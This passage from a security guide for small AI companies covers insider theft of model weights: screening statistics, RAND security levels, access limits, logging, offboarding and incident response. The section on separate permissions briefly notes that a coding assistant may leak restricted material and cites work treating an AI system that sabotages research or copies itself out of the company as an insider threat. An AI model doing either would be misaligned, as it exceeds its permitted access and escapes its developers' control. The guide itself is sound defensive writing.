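The brochure advertises searches for links to China, Russia and Iran, and doesn't mention Saudi Arabia. It uses Ding's indictment to show what is at stake, although such a search would probably have found nothing when Google hired him.

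Fivecast's *Discover Hidden Insider Threats Before They Become Risks*, a sponsored case study, describes an applicant who had left a university off their résumé and LinkedIn profile. Fivecast says its tool found the omission and that the university had links to foreign espionage. An ordinary degree check would have missed this because it covers only what the applicant lists. But people also leave out a university because they dropped out or transferred, and a single success that Fivecast chose to publish is little evidence of how often the tool is wrong.

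The Pentagon has turned to AI to vet the academics it funds. Sternstein (2026), in *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties*, reports that the Pentagon had two people overseeing the vetting of 27,000 research awards. David Cattler, who led the government's main vetting agency until 2025, called automated tools "extremely useful" for finding patterns in large datasets but said human analysts must judge context and intent. Under the Pentagon's rules, writing a paper with a scientist in China isn't enough to lose funding. Officials must also consider the researcher's affiliations and outside money.

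A founder considering such a tool should ask how many people it flags per thousand, how many of those turn out to be harmless, and who measured this. The vendor may not know. Very few spies have ever been identified at technology companies, so there are few known cases to test a tool on.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose 1,000 people apply and one of them would steal from the company. That is close to the middle estimate of the extra risk from a Chinese-born engineer over three years, which was 0.12 percent. Suppose also that a check catches 90 percent of real risks and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent applicants. It would probably flag the person who would steal, but it would also flag about 50 innocent people, so fewer than 2 percent of those flagged would be a real risk.

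If *b* is the base rate, meaning the share of applicants who are a real risk, and *f* is the share of innocent people whom the check wrongly flags, then the share of flagged people who are a real risk is

0.9*b* / (0.9*b* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

The table shows how this share changes with both numbers:

| Real risks among applicants | 5% of innocent people flagged | 1% flagged | 0.1% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
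| 1 in 100 | 15% | 48% | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 8.3% | 47% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% | 0.9% | 8.3% |

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, even a check that wrongly flags only one innocent person in a thousand would produce slightly more false flags than true ones. Probably no search of names and public records is that accurate.

The 90 percent is generous too, since most known insiders turned after they joined.

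These numbers are a strong argument against screening every applicant. If the example company checks only its ten finalists each year, a check that wrongly flags 5 percent will produce about one false alarm every two years, which the founders can investigate properly. If the company screened 1,000 applicants, it would get about 50 false alarms. Nobody would have time to read the files, so the founders would probably reject everyone flagged.

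### What to do with a flag

A flag is a reason to look further, and the cheapest next step is to find a second source. If a second check were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, it would clear all but two or three of the 50 innocent people. About one in four of those still flagged would then be a real risk. But requiring both checks to flag someone would catch only 81 percent of real risks. Two vendors that copied the same mistaken record aren't independent, so the second source should be the original document.

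If a tool reports that a finalist wrote a paper with researchers at a Chinese military university, the founder should open the paper and compare the author's name in Chinese characters, email address, employer and dates with the résumé. Often this will show that a different person wrote it.

If the match proves correct, the founder should tell the applicant what the check found and ask about it. The applicant may have worked on a civilian topic, or a former supervisor may have arranged the collaboration. A trained spy would have a good answer ready, so the conversation is much more useful for clearing innocent people than for catching spies. The answers still give the company something to check, and a false one about a current employer or source of income is a better reason to refuse someone than the original flag.

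When doubts remain about an applicant, the company can hire the person and limit their access at first. This works best if all new engineers start with limited access, because the flagged person then only has to wait longer for more. The founders should write down the specific finding that explains the delay and the date they will review it. They should never delay access because of vague unease about someone's background, which would be hard to defend in court and impossible for the engineer to answer. If the evidence suggests that a government is directing someone, the founders should stop investigating and call the FBI.

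### Checks aimed only at Chinese applicants

Title VII forbids running the deeper checks only on Chinese nationals or people with Chinese names, even to save money and even if the company hires some of them. Choosing by name is worse, because it includes American citizens and invites a race discrimination claim under section 1981, which has no cap on damages. Running a tool on everyone doesn't remove the problem if the tool looks mainly for ties to China, because a rejected applicant could argue that it excludes Chinese people in practice.

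Names are also a poor way to identify Chinese nationals. The same Chinese surname can be spelled Chen, Chan or Tan in English, and someone called Lee may be from China, Korea or the United States. A surname filter would flag a third-generation American with a Chinese surname and miss a Chinese national who uses a spouse's surname.

The bigger weakness is that the checks don't cover everyone who poses a risk. North Korean workers apply under American names, and the man convicted of spying on Twitter users for Saudi Arabia was a US citizen. A *New York Times* investigation, summarized by IANS, found that the threat to AI companies also comes from Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors. Even a perfect check on the example company's six Chinese engineers would miss about a third of the company's theft risk under the middle estimate, and about 5 percent under the highest.

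## Limiting and monitoring access after hiring

No check at hiring can identify an engineer who will decide to steal three years later. Limits on access reduce how much that engineer can take, and monitoring gives the company a chance to notice in time. Both apply to everyone in a role, whatever their nationality, and also help against a hacker who has stolen an employee's password.

### RAND's five security levels

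Much of the recent work on AI security uses a scale that RAND published in 2024 after interviewing 32 experts. Each level describes the attackers that a company's defenses should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures that affect insiders |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Each role gets only the access it needs; the company logs who opens the weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops; nobody can edit the logs |
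| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | At most 20 people can copy the weights; two people approve sensitive changes; staff with access go through screening every six months |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Closer monitoring of people with direct access; a delay of at least a day before changes to the code that guards the weights |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, on a network cut off from the outside world |

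RAND left insider threats out of SL2, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. A company could therefore meet every SL2 requirement and still have little protection against its own engineers.

SL3 covers insiders, but RAND designed it with frontier labs in mind. It requires a security team of at least two dozen people, or 5 percent of staff if that is more. At the example company, that would be 24 of the 30 employees. SL3's limit of 20 people who can copy the weights is also too loose for a small company. The example company already meets it, even though all 20 of its engineers can take the model.

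RAND's experts disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to model weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless it falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A small company can mostly ignore this disagreement because it can easily limit access to four or five people. It can realistically aim for SL2 plus the cheaper insider measures from SL3. RAND generally advises organizations to finish one level before paying for the next, but removing unneeded permissions costs so little that a company has no reason to wait.

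In March 2026 Thiergart and colleagues published a draft of the scale's top level, which they hope labs can reach by 2028 or 2029. That level requires two people to be present in the areas that hold the most sensitive systems. In July 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five parallel levels for methods and know-how. RAND's more general *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) helps match safeguards to a system's most relevant risks.

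### Fewer people who can copy the weights

Most engineers need to run the model but never need a copy of its weights. The company can keep the weights on one server and let engineers send it inputs and receive outputs. Someone without permission to copy the weights then can't simply download them, and neither can a thief who steals that person's login.

Setting this up might take one engineer two weeks. Some work will then be slower, because many popular tools for debugging a model or studying how it works require full access to the weights. An engineer who wants to use these tools has to ask one of the few people with that access, or work in a closed environment that lets very little data out.

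This control most often fails because of forgotten copies of the weights. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, notes that developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. An old version saved halfway through training may be nearly as useful to a thief as the finished model. Founders also tend to forget administrators. Whoever runs the company's cloud account can usually grant themselves any permission, so that person belongs on any list of people who can copy the weights.

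RAND suggests another defense, which is to limit how much data can leave the closed environment. For example, each approved researcher might get 1 gigabyte (GB) a month. RAND also advises companies to assume that a thief will compress each weight to four bits, or half a byte, because the model still works fairly well at that size. A model with *n* billion weights then takes 0.5*n* months to smuggle out:

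| Weights in the model | Compressed size | Time for one researcher at 1 GB a month |
|---|---|---|
| 500 billion | 250 GB | 21 years |
| 70 billion | 35 GB | 3 years |
| 7 billion | 3.5 GB | 3.5 months |

The limit works well for the very large models RAND had in mind, but badly for the small ones most small companies own. A stricter limit would hinder ordinary research, so a small company should rely more on giving fewer people access.

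### Separate permissions and second approvals

At the example company, one login opens the code, the customer data and the weights. Separate permissions for each limit what a single thief can take, and they matter most for customer data, which few engineers need every day. Separating permission to read from permission to change also reduces the risk of sabotage, because an intern could then study a colleague's training run without being able to change it.

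The setup might take another two weeks. The bigger drawback is that engineers can no longer look at everything when debugging, so a problem that used to take an hour may have to wait for a colleague. Under deadline pressure, somebody usually gives the whole team full access "for now", and nobody takes it away. Permissions that expire after a week prevent this access from becoming permanent.

AI coding assistants can also undo the separation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with broad access to a company's code may reveal restricted material to employees without permission to see it. An assistant should have only the permissions of the person using it. Thiergart and colleagues also consider an AI system an insider threat if it tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the company.

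A second person should have to approve the most dangerous actions. RAND recommends this for changes to sensitive code, and wants several people, including a senior executive, to approve every full copy of the weights. This protects against one dishonest employee and against honest mistakes. If the example company copies its weights a few times a month and each approval takes ten minutes, the rule takes up little time, but it can delay repairs when a server fails at night and the second person is asleep.

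A rule requiring a second approval fails if colleagues click "approve" without reading the request, which is especially likely among friends in a small team, or if one person can switch the rule off. RAND warns against any way to bypass the rule, but a small company will probably want one for emergencies. Using it should immediately alert everyone who can approve copies.

### Devices, logs and alerts

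A managed device is a laptop or phone whose settings the company controls. The company can encrypt the disk, block USB drives and erase the device if someone loses it. These controls make casual copying harder, but they can't stop an employee from photographing the screen. They cost roughly $15 per person a month. Engineers also lose some time when they need permission to install unusual software, and some will work on their own laptops instead, where the controls don't apply.

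Logs record who opened, copied or changed something. They don't prevent theft, but without them the company may never learn that one happened or be able to prove it in court. Storing them costs a small company a few hundred dollars a month. Cloud services often delete logs after a few months by default, which may be too soon, since Google took nineteen months to notice Linwei Ding's uploads. The most common failure is that nobody reads the logs. Two people could take turns reviewing them for an hour a week, so that neither is the only one checking their own activity.

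Alerts on bulk copying can shorten the delay from months to hours, but they are useful only if they are rare. If each of the 20 engineers set off one false alert a month, the company would get 240 a year, and whoever received them would soon stop looking. The founders could begin with just two alerts, one for any download of the weights and one for any large upload to an address outside the company. An alert on code downloads would be much less useful, because engineers copy the whole repository for ordinary work. A patient thief can still stay below the upload threshold by copying a little at a time.

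A small company can also plant a decoy, such as a file that looks like the weights. RAND notes that many experts think decoys are ineffective, but one takes only an afternoon to set up and should produce hardly any false alarms, because no employee has a reason to open it. Software that learns each employee's habits and flags unusual behavior is harder to justify. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include it at their third level, but at a company with only 20 engineers whose jobs change every few months, the software would have little normal behavior to learn from.

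### When people leave

The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even the least capable attackers could exploit former employees, because success depends mainly on the company's carelessness. For example, a company might close a departing engineer's email account but forget to revoke the cloud key in an old script or change the team's shared password.

A checklist fixes most of this and takes an hour or two for each person who leaves. It should cover accounts, keys, shared passwords, devices and building passes. It should also apply to contractors, whom small companies often forget because they were never on the payroll.

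People who take files often copy them before they resign, so a founder should also review the last 90 days of logs for everyone who leaves. In the final conversation, the founder can ask whether the person still has any company files at home. Many people who do are keeping samples of their own work and will delete them if asked politely, which would cost everybody much less than a lawsuit a year later.

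None of this removes what the engineer has learned. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend informal need-to-know sharing at their second level, and formal compartments with code words and separate confidentiality agreements at the third. They expect the third level's restrictions to start slowing work noticeably. Compartments make little sense for a team of 20 that solves problems by talking to each other, so it is more practical to restrict only the two or three most valuable methods to a smaller group.

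### What the large companies do

Most public information about security inside the frontier labs comes from the press. Wilkins's *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* summarizes a July 2025 *Financial Times* report on new restrictions at OpenAI. The company had reportedly installed fingerprint scanners, reduced the number of employees who could see or discuss sensitive projects, and blocked internet connections unless someone approved them.

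In the November 2026 report that Constantin relayed about OpenAI's tented spaces and Meta's restricted building, the *Financial Times* also wrote that OpenAI kept private and public meeting rooms in separate areas with different entry rules. It added that Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. The newspaper relied on unnamed people familiar with the companies' plans.

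The companies themselves say much less. OpenAI told the newspaper that it protects its technology, data and people "as a matter of national importance", but gave no details. Anthropic said it uses strict vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring.

The figures for counterintelligence hiring come from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks workforces. According to Ma, Anthropic made 33 such hires in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and OpenAI made 22, up from nine in 2025. Nvidia made 16 in 2026. These are an outside firm's counts of new hires, so they don't show how many such staff each company has or what those people do. In August 2025, OpenAI also hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security.

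Public commitments have been weaker than these reports suggest. Nevo, who led the 2024 RAND study, pointed out in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any specific security measures for similarly dangerous models. Nevo was judging the companies' promises, and they may well do more than they promised.

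California and New York now require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from the models they use internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) recommends that these companies report how many people have each level of access and give regulators the details of insider safeguards confidentially, since a public description would help a thief. If companies follow this advice, the public will still depend on leaks to learn those details.

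A small company can count the people who have access to its model weights, which takes a minute, and show the board the number every quarter. It can also block internet connections by default on the server that holds the weights. Fingerprint scanners and tented rooms should come much later, because they don't protect against an engineer who is authorized to be in the room.

### Advice about strangers and travel

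Spies may first approach a target at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and they rarely begin by asking for secrets, according to Eric O'Neill, the former FBI counterintelligence operative quoted by Ma. His warning signs include a relationship that moves unusually fast, persistent questions about sensitive business, requests to meet influential colleagues and encouragement to keep secrets.

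Founders need this advice as much as engineers do.

Nearly all the strangers engineers meet at conferences are harmless, and many are recruiters. The company should ask staff to tell a named person about odd approaches, without asking them to avoid anyone or to report people because of where they come from. Reporting also has to be safe for employees, because the company most needs to hear from an engineer who has already told a stranger too much. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Secure Innovation*, a guide for technology start-ups, recommends making reports easy and routine and handling them without blame.

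The guide also warns that hostile governments can operate more easily abroad than in the United States. A simple rule is to lend travelers a laptop that holds only what they need for the trip, and to suspend their ability to copy weights until they return. The rule should be the same for every traveler and destination, so that it covers a founder at a trade fair in Dubai as well as an engineer visiting family in Wuhan. Two spare laptops cost about $3,000. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add much stricter travel policies at their fourth level and on-site living quarters at their fifth, but a start-up that tried either would soon lose staff.

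### Monitoring without losing trust

Monitoring can drive away employees the company wants to keep. In both RAND studies, the experts disagreed most about measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture. Neither study measured that harm, and nobody seems to have measured it at small AI companies. If losing a hard-to-replace engineer costs $600,000, as estimated earlier, one resignation would cost about four times as much as all the controls in the first-year plan below.

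Secret monitoring is the kind of monitoring most likely to backfire. An engineer who learns by accident that the founders have been reading messages will wonder what else they read, and Chinese engineers may reasonably suspect that the company is watching them in particular. RAND advises telling employees that the company monitors their use of the model weights, partly because this deters theft. The company can explain what it records, who reads the records and how long it keeps them, without disclosing the exact alert thresholds.

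It also helps to monitor valuable files instead of people. A record of every download of the model weights is useful evidence and reveals almost nothing about employees' private lives, whereas webcam images and keystroke records reveal a great deal and would rarely help to catch a thief. The logs should cover the founders too. When an alert arrives, the reviewer can decide whether the event is unusual before looking up whose account it was. In a team of 20, the reviewer will sometimes guess who it was, but the habit still makes it harder to treat the same download differently depending on who did it.

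State laws set some limits on monitoring. New York employers must give new staff written notice of electronic monitoring, and in California everyone in a confidential conversation must agree before anyone records it. The company should also make clear that its controls don't stop anyone from reporting misconduct. Federal law protects employees who confidentially disclose trade secrets to the government or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime.

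Colleagues sometimes notice trouble before software detects it. RAND cites a Defense Department finding that people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases where an employee was convicted of taking data. This doesn't show that worrying behavior predicts theft, because nobody counted the innocent employees who behaved the same way. *Secure Innovation* lists possible signs such as debt, conflicts at work, declining performance and changed work patterns. Most of these would also fit an engineer with a new baby or a dying parent. The guide suggests a response that helps the employee, which is right whether or not there is any risk.

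### A first-year plan for the company of thirty

*Secure Innovation* is part of a joint campaign by the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. ODNI's *Five Eyes Launch Shared Security Advice Campaign for Tech Startups* (2024) announced the campaign that October. The US government has archived its version of the guide and no longer updates it, but the basic advice is still current. The guide lists nationality among the possible checks on applicants, but an American employer should not ask about it for every job.

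The National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Quick Start Guide* (2024) reduces the advice to three steps: putting someone at board level in charge of security, listing the company's most important assets, and adding security to its record of business risks. The guide gives no prices. The costs below assume a day of an engineer's or founder's time is worth $1,500, and the other prices are rough guesses.

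| When | Step | Rough cost | People who can copy the weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | One founder takes charge, lists what is worth stealing and who can reach it, and turns on access logs | $4,500 | 20 |
| Weeks 2–4 | The company moves the weights to one server, deletes other copies and removes 16 engineers' ability to copy them | $15,000 | 4 |
| Month 2 | The founder writes a leaver checklist, a monitoring notice and an incident plan, and a lawyer reviews them | $8,000 | 4 |
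| Month 3 | Everyone gets a managed laptop and a physical login key; the company buys two laptops for travel | $18,000 | 4 |
| Month 4 | Alerts on bulk copying begin, and two people start taking turns to read the logs | $19,000 | 4 |
| Month 5 | Copying the weights, or changing who can copy them, now requires two people | $6,000 | 0 |
| Months 6–9 | The company separates permissions for code and customer data | $15,000 | 0 |
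| Months 10–12 | An outside tester with an ordinary engineer's login tries to steal the weights | $20,000 | 0 |

The steps cost about $106,000 in the first year. If each of the 16 engineers without copying rights also loses an hour a month to waiting, that adds $33,000, bringing the total to about $139,000. Later years should cost about $77,000 each, so three years come to about $290,000. That is slightly less than the $320,000 that limiting access by role would save at the middle estimate of the risk. The savings estimate leaves out any benefit from alerts or second approvals, so the plan is probably better value than these figures suggest, but nobody could calculate by how much.

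A company that can't afford the whole plan should do the first month's work, which costs less than $20,000 and cuts the number of people who can copy the weights from 20 to four. The outside test is the easiest item to postpone, but it is still worth doing eventually because people who set up a system often overlook copies of the weights they have forgotten about.

The four should be the people who need the file for their work, and one of them should also run the cloud account, so that no fifth person can reach it as an administrator. Founders who don't need the file should give up their access. They lose nothing by doing so, and it makes the policy easier to explain to the other 16. From month five, any of the four who tried to steal the file would need a partner or a careless colleague.

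British start-ups can get more help than American ones. The *Secure Innovation* page of the UK government's National Protective Security Authority offers part-funded security reviews to up to 500 early-stage technology organizations. Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan* describes a free tool that gives organizations of up to 50 people a list of actions based on their answers to 25 simple questions. ARIA, a British research funding agency, sets a six-month deadline for earning Cyber Essentials, a basic security certificate. An American founder could adopt the same deadline, since security work without one tends to be postponed in favor of the next product release.

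### When someone comes under suspicion

Suppose an alert shows that an engineer's account copied 35 GB from the weights server late on a Saturday. The engineer may have stolen the model or been making a backup that somebody asked for, or a hacker may have used the engineer's password. The founder should keep all three possibilities open for the first few hours.

The founder should first preserve the records by saving copies of the logs, turning off automatic deletion and starting a dated list of who found what. *Secure Innovation* recommends an incident plan that names who makes decisions, whom to call and who documents each step. Nobody should look through the engineer's laptop out of curiosity, because opening files can alter the evidence.

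The founder should restrict access at almost the same time. If data may still be leaving, the company should suspend the account immediately, even if this alerts a thief. If the copying has clearly stopped, the company can remove only the engineer's access to the weights and take a day to get advice before talking to the engineer. A large company might keep watching quietly to learn more, but a small one usually can't do this well and risks losing more files while it tries.

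The founders should next call an outside lawyer, preferably one they chose when they wrote the plan. The lawyer can hire a specialist to examine the laptop, which may help keep the findings confidential, and can tell the founders what they must not open, such as the engineer's personal email. If the files have gone to a competitor, the lawyer can ask a court to order their return, which is often faster than a criminal case.

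The company should call the FBI if the evidence suggests deliberate theft of trade secrets or any involvement by a foreign government. RAND includes reporting severe breaches to law enforcement as early as SL2. Agents may ask the company to delay confronting the engineer, so it is better to call first. The drawbacks are publicity and long interviews, but a private company can't find out on its own whether a foreign intelligence service is involved.

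The written record should state only which files were copied, when, from which account and to where. It should not mention the engineer's birthplace, and the founders should not search other Chinese engineers' accounts unless the evidence points to them. Before each step, the founders can ask whether they would do the same if an engineer from Ohio had copied the same files. Treating employees differently because of their origin is legally risky, and a founder who has already decided the engineer is a Chinese spy may never check whether someone else was using the account.

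In the conversation, the founder should show the engineer the record and ask for an explanation before making any accusation. If the engineer is acting under a threat to their family, they need their own lawyer and contact with the FBI, and the company should help them get both. If the copy was innocent, the company should restore access the same day, tell the engineer plainly that the matter is closed, and correct whatever instruction led to the copy.
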